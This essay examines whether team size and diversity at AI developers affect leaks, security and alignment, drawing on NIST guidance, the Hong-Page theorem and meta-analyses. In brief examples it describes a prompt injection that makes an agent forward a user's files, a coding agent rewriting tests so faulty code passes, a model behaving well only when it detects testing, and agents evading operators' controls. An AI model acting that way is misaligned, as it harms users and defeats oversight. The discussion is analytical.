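# Team composition in AI organisations and its effect on confidentiality, security and alignment

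## What team composition means and which outcomes it might change

Team composition means the number of people on a team and their disciplines, experience and backgrounds. Organisations that advise developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often recommend a "diverse team" to make AI systems safer. Following this advice might affect whether a company that builds powerful models keeps its secrets, whether its systems withstand attack, and whether its models do what people intend.

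CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes an entry called *Diverse Team* in its catalogue of practices for responsible AI, and says there that a diverse project team "can effectively eliminate bias". It recommends a mix of gender, race, age, sexual orientation and expertise. It also lists privacy, security, reliability and safety among the principles that the practice serves, so the benefits it claims extend well beyond reducing bias. CSIRO offers little evidence for these benefits. Under "known uses" it cites Google's diversity report for 2022, commitments by Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI's use of outside experts to test ChatGPT, but it gives no measured change in bias for any of them. The drawbacks it lists include misunderstanding between team members and conflict that lowers productivity.

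Microsoft made a similar claim about security in a 2019 blog post, suggesting that more diverse teams may produce models that better resist attack. As evidence, it cited one of its own products, which had detected and blocked the Emotet malware in milliseconds. Microsoft did not compare the team behind the product with a less diverse one. It also recommended layering several different models, and the speed could have come from the models alone.

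The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Item GOVERN 3.1 in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about mapping, measuring and managing risks throughout a system's life. As examples, NIST gives diversity of "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds". The item sets a condition on how an organisation makes decisions, but does not promise that fewer harms will follow. Elsewhere in the same text, NIST argues that people in a diverse team share ideas and assumptions more openly, which "can create opportunities to surface problems".

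*Govern*, the chapter on this part of the framework in NIST's accompanying playbook, lists nine references under GOVERN 3.1. They include a field experiment on programmers, an article on diversity in work groups, a study of top management teams and a piece from the *Harvard Business Review*. Judging by their titles, none deals with leaks or attacks. The wording of GOVERN 3.1 may also change. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is in progress.

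### The people at a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its day. Researchers design and run the training, and engineers build the computing systems and the products. Security staff protect the networks and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Policy staff write usage rules and deal with governments.

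Other people who do important work may not be employees. Raters, often contractors, judge a model's outputs, and the company uses their judgements to train or test the model. Outside testers may join a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail before others do. CSIRO describes one such exercise, in which OpenAI worked with various experts and the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The tasks included running a phishing attack against a particular person, hiding traces on a server, and using an online service to get humans to do simple jobs.

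These people differ in what they can access and what they can change. A rater may influence a model's answers without having access to its weights. An engineer who maintains the servers may be able to copy the weights but have no say in how the model behaves. Anyone who makes a claim about "the team" therefore has to specify which people it covers.

### Four meanings of composition

Advice about team composition does not distinguish between four things that a manager could change one at a time: the mix of disciplines, the mix of backgrounds, the number of specialists, and who holds which post.

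Job-related diversity means differences in function, discipline or length of service, such as those created by adding a lawyer or a psychologist to a group of machine-learning engineers. Demographic diversity covers attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity and nationality, while cognitive diversity covers education, knowledge, values and ways of thinking. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) instead distinguishes value diversity (beliefs and goals), informational diversity (experience, technical knowledge and education) and social diversity (gender, age, race and ethnicity), and uses "cognitive" only for the ways in which people reason and process information. Because researchers define the categories differently, two studies of "diverse teams" may have measured quite different things.

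In *What's the Difference?*, Harrison and Klein (2007) observed that a decade of management research on diversity had produced few clear or consistent findings, and proposed splitting the concept into separation, variety and disparity. Separation is distance between opinions or attitudes, as when half a team wants to release a model and half wants to hold it back. Variety, which advocates of diverse teams usually have in mind, is difference in kind, such as a range of professions. Disparity is inequality in something that people value, such as pay or rank. A safety specialist who joins a team of engineers may bring all three by having a different profession, a different view of the release date and less standing than anyone else on the team.

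The number of specialists on a team is distinct from the mix, and Blau's index, a common measure of variety, measures only the mix. It equals 1 − Σp², where p is the share of the team in each category. This is the probability that two random draws from the team, with replacement, land in different categories. A team of five engineers and one security specialist scores 1 − (25/36 + 1/36), or about 0.28. A team of fifty engineers and ten security specialists has the same score, but it has ten times as many people looking for weaknesses and ten times as many who might leak something.

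Who holds which post is a separate aspect of team composition. Two companies could employ identical staffs, but one might put a security engineer in charge of releases while the other gives that job to a product manager. A headcount or a diversity index would be the same for both.

*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Sina Fazelpour and Maria De-Arteaga, 2021) separates epistemic reasons for diversity from political ones, and argues that the reason should guide the choice of measure. An epistemic reason would be that a mixed group notices more, while a political reason would be that the people a system affects deserve a part in making it. Evidence about leaks, attacks and model behaviour bears only on the epistemic reason. A company could fully accept the political reason without knowing whether a mixed team made its model weights any safer.

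### Structure, incentives and authority

Two organisations can have teams with the same composition but run them with different structures, incentives and decision authority. Structure is how an organisation arranges duties and reporting lines. Incentives are what people stand to gain or lose when they raise a problem. Decision authority is the power to stop, delay or change a release, rather than only advise on it.

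NIST covers most of this in items separate from GOVERN 3.1. It asks for clear roles and lines of communication in GOVERN 2.1 and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk in GOVERN 2.3. In MEASURE 1.3, it asks organisations to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, in regular assessments. An organisation could follow or ignore all of these items whether its staff is uniform or mixed.

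In its commentary on GOVERN 3.1, NIST accepts that "unstated organizational incentives" can override the benefits of a diverse team when senior leaders are not committed to it. The same guidance describes "effective challenge", in which experts question design decisions and have the authority and stature to change them. This depends on the team's composition, because someone must have the right knowledge, but also on the organisation's structure, because that person needs a post with real power.

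The effects of team composition are hard to isolate because companies tend to change several things together. For example, a developer might hire five security engineers and give its head of security a veto over releases in the same month. If attackers then succeed less often, the cause may be the hires, the veto, or both, if neither works alone. Reorganisations pose a similar problem, since a company can dissolve a safety team but still employ all its members.

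### Confidentiality, security and alignment

Confidentiality means keeping model weights, research and user data from people not entitled to them. It fails, for example, when an engineer copies a file of weights to a personal account before leaving for a competitor. That engineer is an insider, an employee or contractor with authorised access who leaks, steals or does damage, on purpose or by mistake. The obvious measure is the number of known leaks and thefts, preferably per person with access, though this misses any that went undetected.

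Security is how well an organisation's systems and models resist attack and misuse. Confidentiality is part of security, but insiders raise enough distinct problems to justify treating it separately. Security can also fail without an insider. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page. An AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending mail) reads the page while working for a user and forwards the user's files to the attacker. A draft taxonomy of attacks and defences from NIST (2026) emphasises agents and classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Investigators can measure security by counting breaches, counting vulnerabilities for a given amount of code, or recording how often a red team's attacks succeed.

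Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program that fails its tests might instead rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. The agent has then failed to do what the user wanted, even though nobody has stolen or attacked anything. Testers can measure alignment by running a model through many such situations and recording how often it breaks an instruction, misleads the user or goes beyond the task. The result may not hold in situations they didn't test.

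A system can do well on one of these outcomes and poorly on another. NIST's framework gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as one example of an undesirable combination. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is also considering dividing its revised guidance on responding to incidents into two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. The categories also overlap. If an agent evades its operator's controls and enters another company's network, both alignment and security have failed.

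Much of the advice about diverse teams concerns bias, which fits only partly into this scheme. A recruitment model that marks down women is misaligned if its developers meant it to judge skill. If a mixed team corrected such a model, that would be evidence about one kind of alignment failure. It would be weaker evidence about whether team composition affects the risk of an agent deceiving its users, and weaker still about the risk of model weights being stolen.

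All of these measures count only the failures that people find, and finding failures is the job of security and safety specialists. A company that doubles its security staff may record more vulnerabilities the following year because more people are looking, even if its systems have improved.

### Why it is hard to show that staffing is the cause

No known study measures how the composition of a staff affects the alignment of a frontier model. Even with good data, such a study would be difficult because companies choose their employees. Leaders who worry about safety may hire more safety researchers, but they may also allow longer testing, restrict access to model weights and delay releases. Comparing their company with a less cautious one would not separate the effect of the researchers from the effects of these other decisions. Security outcomes can also affect hiring. Companies hire security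 staff after a breach, so the companies with the most security staff could be those with the worst security records.

De Souza Santos and colleagues chose four AI projects at a software company partly because participants were available and the company would let them talk. Although this selection method is reasonable for learning how people understand their work, it is a poor way to find projects where a mixed team made no difference or did harm.

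Measuring teams repeatedly makes it a little easier to tell cause from effect. *Time, Teams, and Task Performance*, a paper in the *Academy of Management Journal*, used data collected in four waves and argued that this supports firmer conclusions than earlier studies, which had measured everything at one time. If a team's make-up changes before its results do, the results cannot have caused the change. A third factor could still have caused both, such as a new chief executive who hires differently and also tightens controls. Randomly assigning people to teams deals with that problem, but few companies would do this for a frontier project.

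Serious incidents are also rare, which limits what anyone can learn from a company's record. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer suffers one serious leak every five years on average, that leaks occur independently, and that better staffing would halve the rate. The chance of no leak over three years would be about 55 per cent with the old staff and 74 per cent with the new, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the change had worked. To detect a halving reliably (with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect), a researcher would need somewhat more than 200 company-years of records on each side of the comparison, and there are too few frontier developers to provide them. Researchers can study more frequent events, such as software vulnerabilities or failures in tests, but must then show that these are correlated with serious incidents.

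When reporting is voluntary, a company's published list of incidents reflects its willingness to report as well as its conduct. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. They cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and they recommend notifying the government, among other steps. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A developer with a large safety staff may find and publish more incidents than a rival that barely looks for them, and a ranking based on their lists would then put the rival first.

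## Theory: when a mixed team should catch more errors, and when a larger one should leak more

We cannot yet tell from company records whether mixed teams do better, but advocates of diversity often cite a mathematical result that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team picked at random from a varied pool did better than a team of the pool's best individual solvers. They argued that the best solvers in a large pool tend to be similar, so each adds little to what the others can already do.

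Hong and Page wrote about one kind of cognitive diversity, differences in how people represent a problem and search for an answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, this did not necessarily include differences in race, gender, age or life experience. Anyone who applies the result to demographic diversity has to also assume that people from different backgrounds search differently for an answer to the problem at hand.

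### The Hong-Page theorem

The result has two parts, a computer simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height, and a higher point is a better answer. A solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. Starting at point 100, this solver checks point 103 and moves there if it is higher. It then tries a step of 7, then 11, then 3 again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. In a group, the next member starts where the previous one stopped, and the group stops when no member can find a higher point.

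In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes. The random groups reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for groups of the nine best individuals, and did better in 97.6 per cent of the runs. The best individuals were often nearly identical. On one landscape, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their three step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

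The theorem supports a similar point without the ring. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates it with four possible answers, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One solver, Ann, can improve a to b and c to d. Ben can only improve b to c, and Cal can only improve a to b. Ann is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75 over the four starting points, while Ben and Cal each average about 0.69. But Ann gets stuck at b, and so would any number of copies of her. Ann and Ben together always reach d. Even Ben and Cal, the two weaker solvers, average 0.81 as a pair, more than Ann alone. Cal differs from both Ann and Ben but adds nothing to their team, because a different colleague helps only by covering a gap that the others leave.

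The theorem depends on strict conditions, and Romaniega counts ten of them. All solvers must agree on how good each answer is, and there must be one best answer and no ties. No solver ever makes an answer worse or gains anything from a second try, and none can find the best answer from every starting point. For every answer short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it. One solver must be better on average than all the others. Solvers take turns until everyone is stuck, and the pool holds unlimited copies of each solver. Under these conditions, for large enough numbers, a randomly selected group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers.

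Several of these conditions are doubtful for a team reviewing an AI model. A safety researcher and a product manager may disagree about whether a model that refuses more requests is an improvement, which breaks the condition that everyone judges answers by the same standard. Reviewers can also make a system worse, for example when a patch for one failure causes another. The release date may also arrive long before the reviewers run out of improvements to suggest.

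### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated. Her counterexample contained two answers of equal value, and a whole group of solvers could get stuck moving back and forth between them without reaching the best answer. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the repaired version is trivial, because its conditions already guarantee that the full set of solvers will find the best answer and that copies of a single solver sometimes won't.

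Thompson illustrated the role of the copies with a die whose six faces each stand for a different solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty solvers will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best one, and this group will lose to the first. Page had advised employers choosing 200 people from a pool of thousands to keep the theorem in mind and "seek out difference". Thompson replied that the theorem did not apply to hiring, because employers do not choose from a pool of clones.

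Thompson also reproduced the simulation but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page measure diversity by counting the positions in which two solvers' lists disagree, which Thompson remarked could just as well be called hostility. When she built groups that scored as high as possible on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She therefore attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve searches.

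*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejected her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but found considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues tested whether randomness explains why random groups do well. They used a fixed rule to build groups whose lists covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. Randomness therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Random groups seem to do well because they cover more of the possible approaches than the best individuals do, which is also why Ben is useful to Ann and Cal is not.

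Grim and colleagues also found conditions under which the result fails. On a purely random landscape, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. The researchers made smoother landscapes by setting random heights at intervals and joining them with straight lines, and skill then carried over from one landscape to another. With step lengths of up to 12, groups of the best individuals won once the average interval exceeded about four points, although the margin was small (0.760 against 0.756 at an interval of six). Random groups regained the lead when the longest available step was about three times the interval or more. Random selection also did better when groups were larger, while selecting the best individuals did better when they were smaller.

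Whether an AI developer should favour the strongest specialists or a wider mix of approaches depends largely on how well skill at one problem carries over to the next. An engineer who has found many memory errors in one program will probably find them in another, so hiring the strongest specialists seems sensible for that work. Nobody knows how far skill at finding one kind of deceptive behaviour in a model carries over to a new kind. If it carries over poorly, covering many approaches should matter more.

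The critics disagree about how much the models can show. Romaniega replaced the original conditions with ones he considers more realistic, excluding the clones, and derived a theorem in which ability outweighs diversity, though he still counts diversity as an important factor. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), who replicated and analysed the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. Their conclusion seems right. Hong and Page showed that a mixed team can win, which refutes the idea that a manager should always rank candidates and take the top ones, but a manager cannot use the theorem to work out whether a particular team would gain from a lawyer or a psychologist.

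In such models, how people are arranged matters as well as who is selected. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated people solving problems while communicating with their neighbours. When people differed in ability, mixing them locally worked best at every time scale. When they differed in knowledge, keeping similar people together worked better in the long run because it preserved more variety across the network. A company could have the right mix of specialists and still lose some of the benefit by spreading them one to a team.

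### Averaging two judgements

As well as searching for solutions, reviewers often have to estimate quantities, such as how often a model will break its instructions after release. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimates of this kind, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

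Suppose two reviewers each give an estimate equal to the truth plus a shared bias b and an individual error. The individual errors average zero over many cases and have a standard deviation of s, which measures their typical size. Their correlation, c, is 1 if the two reviewers' individual errors always match and 0 if one reviewer's error does not help predict the other's.

Averaging the two estimates leaves the bias at b. The variance of the averaged individual errors is (s² + s² + 2cs²)/4 = s²(1 + c)/2. The expected squared error is therefore b² + s²(1 + c)/2 for the average, compared with b² + s² for a single reviewer.

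As an invented example, let b be 2 percentage points and s be 4. One reviewer has an expected squared error of 4 + 16 = 20. Adding a second reviewer who thinks much like the first (c = 0.8) reduces it only to 18.4, while adding one who works differently (c = 0.2) reduces it to 13.6.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind does not close the gap. With n similar reviewers the expected squared error is b² + s²[1 + (n − 1)c]/n, which approaches b² + cs² as n grows. In the same illustration, the error would stay above 16.8 however many similar reviewers were added, so two dissimilar reviewers would beat a hundred similar ones. This is the clearest theoretical argument for adding a dissimilar reviewer rather than another similar one, but its strength depends on the real value of c, which only experiments can determine.

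The dissimilar reviewer must also be accurate enough. If that reviewer's individual spread is 5 instead of 4, the pair's expected squared error is about 16.3, still better than the 18.4 from two similar experts. At a spread of 6, the error rises to 19.4, and the company would do better to hire the second expert.

Adding reviewers who share the same bias does not shrink the bias term b². The shared bias might come from written instructions that lead every rater to prefer confident answers, or from a test set that leaves out the situations in which the model fails. Recruiting people with other degrees would not help if they all received the same instructions. A mixed team can reduce bias only if its members have different biases. If one reviewer has a bias of +2, adding a second with a bias of −2 would bring the average to 0, but adding one with a bias of +6 would raise it to 4. The formula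 does not guarantee that a newcomer's bias will be in the opposite direction.

### From noticing a flaw to fixing it

A more accurate review does not by itself make a model safer. Someone has to notice the flaw, someone who has noticed it has to raise it, and someone with decision authority has to act. The probability that a flaw gets fixed is the product of the three:

P(fixed) = P(noticed) × P(raised) × P(acted on)

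The second probability applies only to flaws that someone has noticed, and the third only to flaws that someone has raised.

An invented company in which these probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 fixes 10 per cent of its flaws. If it hires reviewers with different training and the chance of noticing rises to 0.8, it fixes 16 per cent. If it instead keeps its original reviewers but gives their reports more weight, raising the chance of action to 0.9, it fixes 22.5 per cent. Even a team that noticed every flaw would get only 20 per cent fixed if the chance of action stayed at 0.4. Making both changes would raise the figure to 36 per cent. This gain is larger than the two separate gains combined, because better noticing fixes more flaws when managers are more likely to act on reports.

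Which change looks better depends on the numbers chosen. In a company where managers act on nine reports out of ten but reviewers notice only one flaw in ten, hiring better reviewers would be the obvious remedy. How much a more observant team helps depends on how often managers act on its reports, so a company's composition alone cannot determine how many flaws it fixes.

The three probabilities may also affect one another. If people in a diverse team share ideas more openly, as NIST argues, the second would rise, but a lone specialist with little standing might keep quiet, which would lower it. The third can fall when the first rises. If the invented company's managers have time for only a fixed number of repairs, noticing more flaws will lengthen the queue but leave the share of flaws fixed at 10 per cent. The chain also leaves out reviewers' false alarms, which take up the same managers'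 time.

Flaws that are difficult to demonstrate may be the hardest to get through the chain. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answer is hard to prove to others. Some alignment failures seem hard to prove in this way. For example, a reviewer who suspects that a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested may have no single output to show a sceptical manager.

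A case from outside AI shows that a problem can persist when someone with the right knowledge reports it but the organisation does not act. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI, found misconduct in the bureau's forensic laboratory and told his superiors. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, recounts that they did nothing, that the bureau fired Whitehurst after he went to the Department of Justice, and that his vindication took ten years. One case cannot show how often this happens, and historians hear mostly about the people who eventually prevailed.

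### A simple model of leaks

A larger team should be more likely to leak a secret. Suppose that n people have access to a secret, such as a file of model weights, and that each has the same probability q of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all n keep it is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.5 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a leak in a given year is about 10 per cent with 20 people and about 92 per cent with 500.

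Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a close relative of this model to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. He estimated the leak rate from three secrets that insiders had exposed:

| Secret | People, as Grimes counted them | Years to exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
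| Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Misleading forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

The invented rate of 0.5 per cent is about 20 times the highest of these estimates and more than 1,000 times the lowest. For 500 people, the highest estimate implies a yearly risk of about 12 per cent and the lowest implies 0.2 per cent. Without a credible value for q, the formula can give almost any answer, and only records of actual leaks can provide that value.

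Grimes deliberately chose figures that would make q low. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff, although he thought far fewer knew of the programme. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggested the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 25 people had known, Grimes's method would give a rate of about 0.5 per cent, the same as the invented figure. His estimates therefore do not show that 0.5 per cent is too high for a small group with real access.

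Robbins also found a mathematical error. Some of Grimes's curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) accepted that his equation held only for a constant number of people, but said his conclusions stood because they assumed this. Robbins had agreed that the error made little difference to those conclusions.

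Grimes treats the chance of a leak within a year as a yearly rate, which cannot exceed one. His equation therefore gives even an enormous group a 37 per cent chance of keeping its secret through the first year. If each of 500 people has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent, but his equation puts it at 60 per cent. For a group of 20, the two figures are nearly the same.

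Hagen objects that Grimes drew his estimates only from secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that did not, so the method may overstate how readily people leak. Hagen adds that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people in it know a given secret, because managers can divide the work so that most staff see only a part. Hagen nevertheless accepts that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, other things being equal.

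He also disputes Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy. Before Edward Snowden, several people had revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance, to little effect. Snowden succeeded because he had proof. This objection matters less for model weights. A thief who passes the file to a competitor doesn't need to persuade the public, because the competitor can run the model and see that it works.

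The model also assumes that people leak independently, which is false if the same event, such as a round of dismissals, angers many of them at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that q is zero in half of all years and 1 per cent in the other half. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance that 500 people produce at least one leak in a randomly chosen year falls from 92 per cent to about 50 per cent, because all the leaks happen in the bad years.

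The risk also varies from person to person. If 20 of the 500 can copy the weights and have a q of 0.5 per cent, while limited access keeps the rest at 0.01 per cent, the yearly risk is about 14 per cent. Detection also changes the result. Suppose that all 500 have a q of 0.5 per cent, and the company hires ten more security engineers, who also have access but stop half of all attempts. There are now 510 potential leakers, but the yearly risk falls from 92 per cent to 72 per cent. Adding people can therefore reduce leaks if their work lowers everyone's chance of success by enough.

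### When reviewers need access to secrets

The formula for leaks can also describe the benefit of adding reviewers. If each of n reviewers independently has probability d of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − (1 − d)^n. A company that gives more people access to a model so they can examine it raises both the chance of catching a flaw and the chance of a leak.

The table below illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. Each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw and a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights within the year. As in the company described above, someone raises half of the flaws that reviewers notice, and managers act on 40 per cent of those.

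| Reviewers with access | Flaw noticed | Flaw fixed | Weights leaked within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 13% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 20% | 39% |

Going from 10 reviewers to 20 raises the chance of noticing a flaw by 23 percentage points and the risk of a leak by 5. Going from 20 to 50 adds about 12 points to the chance of noticing and 13 to the risk of a leak, and by then the chance of a fix has almost stopped rising. Correlated errors would make the chance of noticing level off sooner, since reviewers who think alike miss the same flaws. A mixed group of 20 might then find more flaws than a uniform group of 50, with less than half the risk of a leak. This is a reason to favour variety over numbers when each additional person needs access to secret information.

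Before deciding whether 30 more reviewers were worth having, a company would have to weigh the harm from a missed flaw against the harm from a leak, as well as compare the percentages. A flaw that lets a model deceive its users might do more or less damage than a leak, depending on what the model can do and who obtains it.

A mixed team can also add reviewers without giving them all access to the model's weights. Raters and many outside testers can work without the weights, so they hardly add to the risk of losing them, although they may still leak what they learn about an unreleased product. Researchers who study a model's internal workings usually need the weights or something close to them, so for that work the conflict between alignment and confidentiality remains.

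Ignoring reviewers may increase the risk of leaks. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee experiment, went to the press after managers did not take his concerns seriously. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, approached a newspaper reporter only after official channels had failed him, according to Hagen. Both men were exposing what they saw as wrongdoing, so their cases are weak evidence about an engineer who steals weights for money. But where staff leak because they are ignored, acting on more of their reports would lower q as well as fix more flaws.

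## Pooled studies of teams in general

Hong and Page showed that a mixed team can beat a team of the best individuals, but their theorem does not show how often this happens at work. Management researchers have spent decades comparing the diversity of real teams with their results. A meta-analysis pools such studies to estimate the average relationship across them.

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) pooled 2,638 correlations from 615 reports on many kinds of teams, including executive teams, research groups and professional sports teams. On average, more diverse teams performed very slightly better. Applying this result to an AI developer assumes that its teams respond to diversity much as other teams do.

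The table below gives the main results. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and an r of 0 means that performance neither rises nor falls with diversity. The 95 per cent confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average correlation. The 80 per cent credibility interval shows how much the true correlations vary around that average, and about four in five of them should fall inside it.

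| Kind of diversity | Correlations pooled | Average r | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2,638 | .024 | .015 to .033 | −.167 to .215 |
| Demographic | 1,105 | .014 | .001 to .026 | −.178 to .205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | .020 | .001 to .039 | −.171 to .212 |
| Job-related | 786 | .042 | .025 to .058 | −.150 to .233 |

If half of all teams have high job-related diversity and half have low, and half of all teams succeed, a correlation of .042 means that about 52 per cent of the more diverse teams succeed, compared with about 48 per cent of the less diverse ones.

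The credibility interval includes much larger differences in both directions. At its upper end, about 62 per cent of the more diverse teams would succeed, against 38 per cent of the others. At its lower end, about 42 per cent of the more diverse teams would succeed, against 58 per cent of the others. A manager can therefore infer little about a particular team from the average.

Much of this spread seems to depend on which differences and which results the researchers chose to compare. A single study might report one correlation between age diversity and sales, and another between professional diversity and the quality of ideas. Of the variance, 91.7 per cent lay between correlations from the same sample of teams and only 1.7 per cent between one sample and another, which suggests that differences between workplaces explain little of the spread.

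### How the researchers judged a small effect

Wallrich and colleagues wrote a registered report, meaning a journal accepted their plan before they began collecting data systematically. This made it harder for them to pick methods that favoured a particular answer. They searched in 13 languages and asked the researchers whose studies they found to share unpublished results.

With thousands of correlations, even a trivial average can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The researchers therefore decided in advance to treat a correlation as substantial only if it was stronger than .1 in either direction. A correlation of .1 accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in performance. They then used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as that threshold, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether the data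 rule out an effect of zero.

The data ruled out an average of .1 for all three kinds of diversity. They also ruled out .05 for demographic and cognitive diversity, but not for job-related diversity. The researchers acknowledge that any such threshold is subjective. A company might value a gain of four percentage points if the staffing change cost little and failure cost a great deal, provided the change caused the gain.

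Journals may prefer striking results, which would distort a pooled average. The researchers checked whether small studies gave different results from large ones, and whether significant correlations were more likely to be published. They found little sign that selective publication had inflated the averages for job-related and cognitive diversity. But for demographic diversity, significant negative correlations appeared only about a third as often as expected under their model, so the true average may be lower than .014.

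Studies designed to test a hypothesis about diversity also reported stronger links than studies that only recorded it among other variables. Reading only the first kind gives too favourable an impression of diversity.

When the researchers kept only objective measures of performance, such as financial results or matches won, the figure for job-related diversity fell from .042 to .025 and the figure for demographic diversity rose from .014 to .025. Chance could explain both changes, but the apparent advantage of job-related diversity may partly reflect the opinions of the people who rated the teams.

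### Complex and creative work

Diversity was more closely linked to performance in research and development teams (.058) than in other teams (.020). Results were similar for outcomes involving creativity or innovation (.056, against .020 for other outcomes). In the terms used above, .058 means that about 53 per cent of the more diverse teams succeed, compared with 47 per cent of the less diverse ones.

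Job-related and cognitive diversity also had more positive links with performance when tasks were more complex, but demographic diversity did not. Tasks counted as highly complex if they required postgraduate education or extensive professional expertise, a definition broad enough to include professional sport. Training or attacking a frontier model would qualify, so the more favourable figures are probably the better guide for AI developers, although none of these averages reached .1.

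Joshi and Roh's earlier meta-analysis, *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, pooled 39 studies of 8,757 teams and also found that context mattered. The direct effects of diversity were very small, but they doubled or tripled in size once Joshi and Roh took industry, occupation and type of team into account. The direct correlation for what they called task-oriented diversity was only about .04, so even tripled it would be about .12.

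Of the studies that Wallrich and colleagues pooled, 48 per cent concerned management teams, most of them at the top of a company. For such teams, performance often means the company's financial results, which depend on much besides who is on the team. The researchers also excluded teams with a median size above 25, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of doubling a security department.

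Most of the data are correlations measured at a single point in time, so success may have produced the diversity, for instance by giving companies more money to hire specialists. The researchers point out that a weak correlation is still informative, because a strong causal effect would normally produce a strong correlation.

A straight-line correlation could also miss a benefit that comes mostly from adding the first specialist. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for a curved relationship. The commonly used Blau index is itself curved. With two categories, raising the minority's share from 0 to 10 per cent increases the index by .18, but raising it from 40 to 50 per cent adds only .02. Few researchers who use the index explain why the first change should count nine times as much as the second.

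### Sharing information and dividing into groups

A mixed team may have more information, but it may also split into camps. In 2004 van Knippenberg and colleagues combined these two possibilities in the categorisation-elaboration model. Elaboration means exchanging, discussing and using information relevant to the task. Categorisation means sorting colleagues into "us" and "them", for example by profession or nationality. In the model, categorisation does harm when it leads to bias against the other group, because people then share less information with that group.

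Any kind of difference can set off either process. A security engineer might warn researchers of an attack they had not considered. After a quarrel over access to the model weights, the same engineer and researchers might stop telling each other anything.

Under this model, the averages could be tiny because the gains from elaboration and the losses from categorisation cancel out. If so, diversity should still predict each process separately. *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance* (Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor) tested this with 218 studies of 37,192 teams and six kinds of diversity: gender, age, ethnicity, education, function and experience. None of the six predicted categorisation. Only ethnic diversity predicted elaboration, and that effect was small and negative (−.07).

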